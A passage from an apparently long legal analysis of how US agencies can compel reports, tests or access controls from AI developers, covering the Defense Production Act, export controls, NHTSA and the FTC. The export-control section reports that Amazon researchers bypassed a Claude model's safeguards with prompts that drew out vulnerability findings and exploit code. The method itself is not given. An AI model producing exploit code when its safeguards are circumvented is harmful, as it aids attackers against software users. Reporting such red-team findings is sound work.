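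The government could still try two arguments for a wider power. The first is that answering a question often takes some work. A company may have to add up the operations in a training run or estimate how quickly it could expand production. If the bureau asked how a model scored on 500 stored questions, the developer could find out overnight, and a sympathetic judge might treat that work as part of preparing a report. That argument would be much harder to make for a trial in which novices spend months in a laboratory to see whether a model helps them grow a virus.

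The other argument relies on the power to inspect property. A developer's weights are its property, and nobody can learn much about a model just by reading them, so officials might claim that inspecting the weights includes running the model, which would create an evaluation duty. The argument has some merit, but it requires a very broad reading of "inspection", which appears in section 705 alongside books, records and premises. A court would want a better reason to think Congress meant to let officials operate a company's most valuable product.

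Section 705 also requires the president to have rules ensuring that officials define an inquiry's purpose in advance and that no federal or other responsible agency already holds adequate data. The second requirement has become more important since 2024 because the Commerce Department's own specialists now test models from the five major US labs under voluntary agreements. A developer that received a new survey could argue that the department already had what it needed. The bureau would then have to identify something missing, such as the developer's internal test results or its arrangements for protecting the weights.

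### Would a court accept the reporting duty?

The DPA's text mostly doesn't limit the Act to wartime or to military goods. Section 705 doesn't require an emergency. The Act's definition of "national defense" includes energy production, homeland security and space, and Congress has since added emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents have used the Act for vaccine contracts and deliveries of baby formula, and Congress has kept renewing it. Critics can still argue from the statute's history that Congress wrote it to make factories produce tanks and steel during a war, and that Biden used it in peacetime to monitor software.

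Developers could also object that the proposed rule had no link to any defence order. It would have applied to a company that had never sold anything to the military. The bureau answered that manufacturers of aircraft, missile launchers, radar and cybersecurity software were already using AI, and that the government therefore needed to know four things:

- whether American companies would produce enough advanced models for the defence industry to use
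- whether those models would work safely and reliably
- whether attackers could disable or manipulate them
- whether hostile states or groups could use them to develop weapons or pose other threats.

The first three are normal concerns for anyone who depends on a supplier. The last is harder to connect to industrial capacity, because a model's ability to help a terrorist has little to do with whether the army can buy it. The bureau said the answers would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counter such dangers. This justification is plausible but rather indirect, and it is the main one for asking about biological weapons and self-replication. The questions that matter most for safety would therefore have the weakest support in the Act.

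The link to defence is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2024. The Pentagon now has contracts with leading developers and has threatened to compel access to one company's model.

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" has turned the Act into a general-purpose economic tool for presidents of both parties. His complaint is mainly about subsidies, but it has some force against reporting requirements too. If the government can question any industry whose products soldiers might use, it can probably question almost any industry.

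The FCC faces a similar objection to its claims of authority over AI, but the government has a much stronger answer under the DPA. Section 705 applies to "any person", expressly mentions reports and lets the president judge what is "necessary or appropriate". That wording would also make it hard for a developer to win under the major questions doctrine.

A long record of similar surveys also helps the government, because a judge would see a familiar power applied to a new industry. The bureau already had regulations for collecting data on the defence industry, and it proposed to add the AI rule to them. In November 2026 the bureau and the Pentagon announced a new survey, of about 500 manufacturers, to find out what was holding back 3D printing in the defence industry, according to Newsroom America.

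That record doesn't fully cover the proposed rule, which would have created a permanent duty to report every quarter. An industrial survey usually studies a whole sector for a limited time. Section 705 doesn't limit how often the president may ask for information, but a permanent system could look more like supervision of AI safety than a study of industrial capacity. Repeating the January 2024 survey would be the safest option in court. A quarterly rule would probably survive too, although a judge might strike out questions that the bureau couldn't connect to defence.

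### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic did not want the military to use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The next day, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, the Act's main power of compulsion. He called this an enormous escalation from Biden's use of Title VII.

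The government routinely uses Title I to get priority when buying products that companies already sell. But Title I also lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Courts have had little chance to decide how far these wider powers extend, because the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

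The Pentagon might have demanded Anthropic's model, Claude, without the restrictions in its contract. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such version, so the government was demanding a new product, which the Act doesn't clearly allow. Rozenshtein thought both arguments were respectable, but that the Act's broad language on allocation arguably favoured the government.

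A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions would have been harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and forcing a company to change how its model responds could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Commerce Department's regulations also let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, unless the department directs otherwise.

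That regulation would also make it harder to use Title I to require safety tests. An official who accepted that section 705 covers only reports might try to order a test as a service under a government contract. A developer that tests its own models but doesn't sell testing to customers could refuse the order on the ground that it doesn't perform that service. The department could override the refusal, and a court would then have to decide whether the Act lets the government compel a service the company has never offered.

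The Pentagon does not appear to have issued an order under the Act, so these questions remain open. Biden's reporting requirements would have made it harder for Anthropic to argue in its defence that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. Rozenshtein points out that Republicans had called those requirements "overreach".

### When does the Act expire?

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, but has let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. During the 2025 lapse, according to Inside Government Contracts, the government lost its authority to issue priority ratings for contracts and to finance industrial projects. A few sections have no expiry date and stayed in force.

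Congress has since renewed the Act for short periods. In November 2025 it extended the Act to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and in December it extended it again to 30 September. Section 2004 of a temporary spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then moved the date to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), so this time the Act did not lapse.

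On 5 December 2026 the Act therefore had six days left. Another temporary spending bill seems likely. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), by the law firm Akin, reports that the White House budget office has asked for one lasting until 31 March. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reports that Representative Joe Courtney expects one to run into March. Congress could extend the Act in the same bill, as it did in September, but it would have to do so expressly.

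Section 705 might remain in force after most of the DPA expires. The president holds its powers while the DPA "is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter", which on its face would extend them to December 2028. But Congress didn't include section 705 among the sections it exempted from the expiry date, so a developer could argue that it expires with the others. That reading would leave the two-year clause with no effect, and courts try to avoid such readings. Even if section 705 survived, officials could use it only to enforce or administer the DPA, little of which would remain. The bureau could probably finish an existing inquiry, but a new survey of AI developers would be risky.

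The laws on the armed forces offer a possible substitute. A section of the U.S. Code titled *Data collection authority of President*, worded almost the same as the DPA's provision, lets the president require information and reports to administer several chapters of title 10, the part of the Code that governs the military. This power has no two-year limit. Officials would have to show that reports from AI developers served one of those chapters, and they couldn't rely on the 2024 survey as a precedent, because the bureau conducted it under the DPA.

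Congress is also considering a longer renewal. The House Financial Services Committee approved the DPA Modernization Act by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. The bill would extend the DPA to 30 September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also add public health emergencies to the definition of national defence, which would make it easier to justify questions about models and dangerous pathogens.

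The bill would restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. To repeat Hegseth's threat, a defense secretary would first need the president to declare an emergency that fit the demand. The restriction wouldn't apply to section 705, so the bureau could still send surveys without an emergency. A new subcommittee would study how AI and other emerging technologies affect national defense. None of the changes the Congressional Research Service describes would let the president order a developer to test a model.

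## Can export-control law be used to hold back a model until it is tested?

In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to take two AI models off the market. It let them return after their developer had improved the safeguards and government researchers had tested them. The government's power came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations restrict what American companies may send abroad. They are run by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had also proposed the quarterly reports under the DPA. The 2018 Act is permanent, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). It also gives the bureau more power than section 705 of the DPA does, because the bureau can forbid an export until the company has a licence.

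### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

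The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor, and later reported that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

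On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He told the company to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

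Two and a half weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, which stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing team, tried the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

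### How a letter can create a licence requirement

The bureau normally publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check their products against it. It can also send one company an is-informed letter, which immediately requires a licence for a named export even if the list doesn't cover it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the bureau has fairly regularly used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before it announced wider restrictions.

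The bureau had introduced its controls on exports to foreign military intelligence through a published rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). The June letter bound only Anthropic, and the public learned its wording from the press. Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models.

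The order also relied on the idea of a deemed export, which under the regulations is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled designs to an Indian colleague who isn't a permanent resident, the law treats that as an export to India.

### Is using a model an export?

Sending a model's weights abroad would be an export if the regulations cover weights. But people who use Fable 5 never receive its weights; they send prompts to a server and get answers back. A control on the weights would therefore mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that it could exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

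The government has difficulty treating ordinary users' access to a model as a release of technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when it is exchanged with a foreign person in speech or writing. A chatbot user doesn't see the model's source code or design. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 the bureau said potential access to technology isn't a release, and calls the opposite reading "a considerable stretch".

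The bureau's record also counts against the order. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using cloud software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in late June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove a doubt. But together they suggest that neither the bureau nor the House thought existing law clearly covered remote use.

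The Commerce Department could argue that giving someone access to a model amounts to releasing it, because of distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard Law Review counters that the regulations exclude object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like the original source code.

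That comparison doesn't help users outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* excludes object code only when a company gives it to a foreign person in the United States, and sending it abroad can still be an export. The government could similarly argue that a model's answers are exports when they go to a user in another country. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of what a model writes, such as help with a cyberattack.

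This is probably the government's best argument, but it supports a control on dangerous answers, and Lutnick's order also blocked harmless uses, such as a student in Madrid checking an essay with Fable 5. To justify a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably separate dangerous uses from harmless ones. That is a question of fact, so judges would normally defer to the government's evidence. If the department's own researchers found the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic reports, that evidence might not have helped the government much.

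Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for widely available software, an argument the Harvard Law Review describes as plausible. It would have been awkward to combine with the other arguments, because if users never receive the model, it is hard to say that Anthropic has published it.

### Did the government need an interagency review?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the order, and each leaves part of it open to legal challenge. The first was section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It lets the commerce secretary impose interim controls by "informing a person that a license is required", so Congress had approved the use of letters. But the secretary may use this power only for technology that the government has identified through an interagency process. The president leads that process with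 the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and it must include a period for public comment.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether he had gone through the interagency and public process and, if not, why he could bypass it. They cited the wrong subsection, one that lists factors for deciding how strict a control should be, but the requirement they described does exist.

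Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, gave the department's answer at a House hearing on 14 July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said other departments review licence applications, but is-informed letters don't necessarily follow the same process. His answer does not address the process in section 4817, which decides whether a technology falls under the section before any company applies for a licence. The government does not appear to have identified AI models through that process.

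Kessler's answer is stronger on the second ground, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which requires no such process. Under that section, the Bureau of Industry and Security may require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or several other listed countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis, but the firm knew of no precedent for using the section to require licences for every foreign person in every country.

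The government could reply that a Russian intelligence agency might open an account through a company in Portugal, so an order limited to Russia would achieve little. That would justify covering many countries that aren't on the list, but it is a weaker reason for cutting off Anthropic's own engineers in California.

If a court accepted only one of the two grounds, it would then have to decide whether that ground could support the whole order. Section 4817 has no list of target countries, but it requires the identification process. Section 744.22(b) does not require that process but concerns only certain countries' military intelligence.

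### Which challenges remain open?

A company that thinks an agency has exceeded its powers usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code prevents most such suits over functions exercised under the 2018 Act by exempting those functions, with narrow exceptions, from the APA's sections on notice and comment and on judicial review.

The bureau could therefore have published a general rule on AI models without asking for comments under the APA, but a letter was quicker and more private. Because a letter doesn't change the regulations, it also avoided a requirement that the president explain proposed changes to them to two congressional committees in advance. The APA exemption doesn't remove the public comment period in section 4817, which comes from the 2018 Act itself, although a company would still need a way to get its complaint into court.

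| Argument against the order | Can a company still make it? |
|---|---|
| The bureau should have used the APA's notice-and-comment process | No |
| The decision was arbitrary under the APA | No |
| The order went beyond the 2018 Act | Probably, but it would be hard to win |
| The order violated the Constitution | Probably |
| The order was invalid, so the company owes no penalty for ignoring it | Probably, at great risk |

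Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators and employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. It had lost access to Fable 5 and argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). Courts can sometimes hear this kind of claim outside the APA. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said such a claim succeeds only if an agency has gone entirely beyond its powers and broken a specific prohibition in a statute. A judge could therefore think the bureau had read "export" too broadly and still dismiss the case.

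*Loper Bright* might not help the company either. The Supreme Court based that decision on a section of the APA that does not apply under the 2018 Act. The government could therefore argue that judges should still defer to the bureau about what counts as an export, though the argument might fail.

Legion had a more promising argument about "informational materials", such as books and films, which US sanctions law protects from some government controls. Section 4817 says the secretary "may not control" technology that the sanctions law protects in this way. This looks like the kind of specific prohibition the Supreme Court had in mind, though the Harvard Law Review treats export-control law as lacking this protection. Legion would still have had to persuade a judge that a model or its answers are informational materials, and the argument wouldn't have defeated the order's second ground.

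Constitutional claims are probably easier to bring, because courts are reluctant to assume that Congress has barred such claims. Anthropic has had mixed results in a separate dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the label and found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, as reported in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But a divided appeals court panel in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

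Anthropic could have argued that the June order was retaliation too. Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated it, and competitors with comparable models faced no restrictions. But Amazon's findings gave the Commerce Department a reason to act unrelated to the Pentagon. The company could also have ignored the order and challenged it when the government sought a penalty. Few executives would try this, because a wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison.

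No court appears to have ruled on the order. Legion dropped its case after the order was withdrawn, as Sawicki reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026), and Anthropic does not appear to have sued. Anyone who sued now would have to explain what was left for a court to decide. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2023), a case about files for 3D-printed guns, the government argued that nothing was left to decide once the State Department had stopped regulating the files' export. A new plaintiff could answer that Lutnick has reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back.

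### How a licence requirement led to testing

No rule required Anthropic to let the government test its new safeguards, but the company couldn't sell Fable 5 until officials were satisfied. Anthropic negotiated instead of applying for a licence, which it was unlikely to get because the bureau reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial.

In his withdrawal letter, Lutnick relied on the bureau's new risk assessment and several commitments from Anthropic, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). The company had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Anthropic also announced that government partners would get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security,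 so they could run their own evaluations before a broad release.

These promises give the government something close to the evaluation duty that section 705 of the DPA doesn't provide. Kessler told Congress that assessing models is the job of the Commerce Department's testers, not his bureau. In June the department combined the testers' expertise with the bureau's power over exports. If Anthropic broke its promises, Lutnick could restore the licence requirement without first proving that anyone had been harmed.

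The order may also have influenced other companies. Kessler said developers now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. On 26 June, according to Mayer Brown, another developer announced it would first release its new models to a small group of partners, as the government had asked. No reported licence requirement forced it to.

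Officials can't use this power on every model. A developer that served only verified Americans and employed no foreign persons on the project would not need a license, although it would lose a large part of its market and much of its talent. The June order also worked because Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls, so it could cut off access. If a company has already posted a model's weights for anyone to download, the bureau can't get them back.

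The government also did not hold Fable 5 back before its release, and the order came three days after the launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had worked with officials to test the model in the weeks before the release, and that a person close to the company told Reuters officials had approved it. The bureau could send a letter before a future launch, but it would need to know enough about the model to describe the risk.

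Many of the objections concern the lack of a published standard. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, argues that the government has the means to test models but hasn't said which results lead to which restrictions. One possible standard would restrict a model only if it gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Under that standard, Anthropic's finding that other models produced the same exploit code would have been a strong defence. Another would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, which would cover almost every leading model. Hoefer sees some sense in the second standard, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread.

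At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler called the restrictions a step towards government-wide standards (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards, US official says*), but he also told the committee that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote a letter calling for a framework in statute. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it too wanted a transparent process set out in law.

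The bureau could let every developer check in advance whether its model needs a licence, without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau publish the technical features that concern it in category 0Y521, a holding category on the export-control list. If a developer sued, though, the bureau would still have to defend its view that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

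## Where do regulators already impose reports or assessments on AI developers?

Three US regulators already require reports or written assessments from companies that build or use AI. They rely on statutes about vehicle safety, trade practices and privacy, so their requirements cover particular products and uses, not advanced models in general.

### Crash reports for automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has made companies report crashes involving automated driving since June 2021. It does so under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, first passed in 1966, which lets it require "by general or special order, any person to file reports". The current order is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

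The Act covers "motor vehicle equipment", and the agency treats driving software as equipment. This reading is easy to defend because software that steers a car is part of the car. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) reports that the agency served the original order on 108 companies. The current list includes most carmakers and AI and chip companies such as Helm AI, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

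The order works much like a rule, since it covers a whole industry and applies to future crashes. But it binds only the companies that the agency has named and served, so a start-up has no duty to report until the agency adds it to the list.

The order covers driver-assistance systems, which control steering and speed while a human stays alert, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. A company has to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

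- Within five days of learning about it, if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, this also applies if a vehicle needed towing.
- By the 15th of the following month, for less serious crashes of automated driving systems that damaged property. Damage of $1,000 or less counts only if the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved.

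A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA has used these penalties. In October 2023, after another car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, also hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the agency left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million, and it paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report.

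#### What has changed since 2021?

The agency amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2025 version, in force since 16 June of that year, gave companies more time to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the previous one-day deadline required companies to have staff on call at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. The agency also stopped requiring companies to confirm each month that they had nothing to report. Biden's proposed reporting rule for AI developers under the Defense Production Act would have required similar confirmations every quarter.

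In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) names 106 companies as currently bound and estimates that they will file 9,574 reports a year, including updates. At about two hours each, the reports would take the industry roughly 19,200 hours a year, down from an estimated 31,300 under the previous version. The order runs until April 2028.

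NHTSA also wants to turn its crash reporting order into a regulation. It announced a forthcoming proposal while the previous version of the order was still in force, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, but in May 2026 it still described the proposal as a plan. A regulation would need notice and comment, but it could bind every company in the industry without the agency having to serve each one, and a later administration would need another rulemaking to repeal it.

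No company appears to have challenged the order in court. Most of the 14 comments the agency received in spring 2026 supported keeping the order. The objections it answered concerned matters such as the definition of a crash and whether five days should mean working days, and none disputed the agency's authority.

The order may have one technical weakness. On 6 March 2023, the White House budget office approved the agency's request for this information for three years. By May 2026 the agency was asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had expired. A company that failed to report a crash during any gap in approval could try a defence under the Paperwork Reduction Act, but the defence would not apply outside that gap.

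#### What a crash report can lead to

In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai, a San Diego company that sells a device that adds driver assistance to ordinary cars. Lambert (2026) writes in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the agency learned of five crashes from reports under the order, a consumer complaint and enquiries to police. In each crash, a car using the company's software ran into a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices, and the agency can order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

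The agency had used the same reporting power on comma.ai in 2016, when it sent the company a special order asking about the safety of its first product. The founder, George Hotz, cancelled the product instead of answering. A reporting duty can therefore affect what a company sells even if the agency has no power to approve products in advance, though few large companies would cancel a product to avoid reporting.

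NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to update a report when it receives new information, but not to look for that information. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it data will learn of most serious crashes within minutes. One that relies on customers to call may never hear about them, so it will look safer than it is. Companies also don't have to report how far their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. An incident-reporting duty for AI models would have the same problem unless it also required developers to monitor how people use them.

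#### Why the order doesn't require a driving test

In 2026, some commenters asked NHTSA for independent verification of what companies report. The agency replied that it didn't think this was necessary, and that new design standards such as third-party verification fell outside an incident-reporting scheme.

The agency would use a different part of the Act, which lets it set safety standards for vehicles, to require a driving system to pass a test. Manufacturers must certify that their vehicles meet those standards. The White House budget office, OMB, lists a planned rulemaking on how to assess automated driving, with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The rulemaking was still at the stage of asking for ideas, with a first notice due in October 2026.

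A binding standard for automated vehicles is probably years away. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reported that the agency had dropped a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles a month earlier. Congress had given NHTSA the power to set a test, but the agency collected five years of crash reports without settling on one.

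The agency has more control over companies that need its permission. Zoox needed an exemption to sell rides in its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel and broke eight existing standards. The agency granted the exemption in July on conditions, one of which lets it issue and update authorisations for how the vehicles operate as the technology develops. Hunton calls this a meaningful departure from the usual approach of fixed standards for every vehicle. As with the export-control order against Anthropic, the company accepted supervision to get a product to market.

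### The FTC's special reports

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission require annual or one-off reports and written answers to questions, under oath if it chooses. The power covers most businesses, with exceptions such as banks and common carriers.

On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission used its power to order reports from seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they measure, test and monitor for harm before and after release, especially to children and teenagers. It also asked how they approve the characters that users talk to, make money from engagement, enforce age limits and use what people tell the chatbots. The companies had 45 days to respond.

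These questions are close to a request for red-team results, but a company that had never checked how its chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager could comply by saying so. But its lawyers would be very reluctant to send that answer, particularly if the company had told parents the product was safe, because the commission could then investigate it for deception.

The commission probably kept the number of companies below ten to avoid the Paperwork Reduction Act, which applies when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Below that number, it can send its orders without publishing them for comment or waiting for the White House budget office to approve them. The limit would hardly restrict a study of the most advanced models, since fewer than ten American companies develop them.

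The penalties are much weaker than NHTSA's. A company that still hasn't filed 30 days after the commission notifies it of the default owes a daily penalty. Congress set this at $100 in 1914, and inflation adjustments have raised it to several hundred dollars, which a leading AI developer could pay indefinitely. But the government can also ask a court to order the company to answer, and defying a court is far more expensive. Anyone who wilfully makes a false statement in a report can go to prison for up to three years.

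The commission does not appear to have published findings from the companion study. These studies can take years. The commission sent orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff reported on them in September 2024. An earlier AI study took only a year. In January 2024 the commission asked Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about deals between cloud companies and AI developers, and its staff published a report in January 2025.

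### How much can an agency ask for?

The leading case on such demands began in the 1940s, when the FTC ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing and sales practices. It later told them to file detailed reports on their compliance. Morton Salt and another producer refused. They argued that Congress had meant section 6(b) for general economic surveys, not for checking up on particular companies, and that the commission was on a fishing expedition that violated their constitutional rights.

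The Supreme Court ruled for the Federal Trade Commission in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The court said an agency's demand for information is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and what it seeks is reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't need evidence that anyone has broken the law, and can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody has. The court added that an inquiry could be so sweeping, and so unrelated to a proper subject, that it exceeded the agency's power.

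The salt companies also pointed out that the commission had not previously used section 6(b) in this way. The court answered that judges should look closely at whether a long-unused power exists, but that a power Congress did grant is "not lost by being allowed to lie dormant". That reasoning would help an agency sending its first questions to AI developers. In more recent cases on major questions, courts have been suspicious of novel uses of power, but those cases involved general words, not an express power to require reports.

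In the 1970s, the FTC tested how far the power extended by ordering about 450 of the largest American manufacturers to report their sales, costs and profits separately for each line of business. A company that made both soap and frozen food would have to report how much it earned from each. Many companies didn't keep their accounts in the commission's categories, so they had to divide shared costs, such as advertising and research, among those categories. They complained about the expense and said the results would be unreliable.

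A large group of companies challenged the Federal Trade Commission's Line of Business reporting programme, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it under the *Morton Salt* test in *In re FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978). The court decided that the reporting orders were part of an investigation, not rules, so the commission didn't have to use notice and comment. It also held that companies must accept some cost and inconvenience, as long as the demand doesn't threaten to seriously disrupt their business.

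The decision is probably the best precedent for a detailed, recurring reporting duty on AI developers. The programme was annual, covered hundreds of companies and made them produce figures that didn't already exist in that form. The FTC could cite the decision to defend an order requiring every leading developer to report its safety tests each year, in categories the commission chose.

The 1978 decision is a weaker precedent for ordering a test. A company can work out how its advertising budget splits between soap and frozen food from information it already has, but a developer has to run a new safety trial to learn the result. Nothing in the decision suggests that the commission can make a company carry out research.

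The commission's subject matter also limits what it can ask. Whether a companion chatbot harms children is clearly relevant to its work on unfair and deceptive practices, but whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is further from consumer protection. The commission could argue that it needs developers' test results to check their public claims about the safety of their models. That is a decent argument for asking about risks a company has discussed in public, but it wouldn't easily support a general inquiry into national security.

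### California's privacy agency

The California Privacy Protection Agency has gone further than either federal agency by requiring companies to write assessments they might not otherwise have produced. Voters created the agency in November 2020 by approving Proposition 24, which amended the California Consumer Privacy Act. The amended Act requires the agency to write rules on risk assessments by businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to privacy or security. It also requires rules on people's rights to find out about, and opt out of, "automated decisionmaking technology".

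The agency therefore had an express instruction to regulate automated decisions. The dispute was about how much AI that phrase covers.

#### What did the agency remove?

The agency's November 2024 draft defined automated decision-making to include software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The draft also mentioned AI by name, and would have required a risk assessment from any business that used personal information to train AI *capable* of certain uses, including generating deepfakes and running large language models. Almost every developer of a leading chatbot would probably have needed one, because text collected from the internet is full of personal information.

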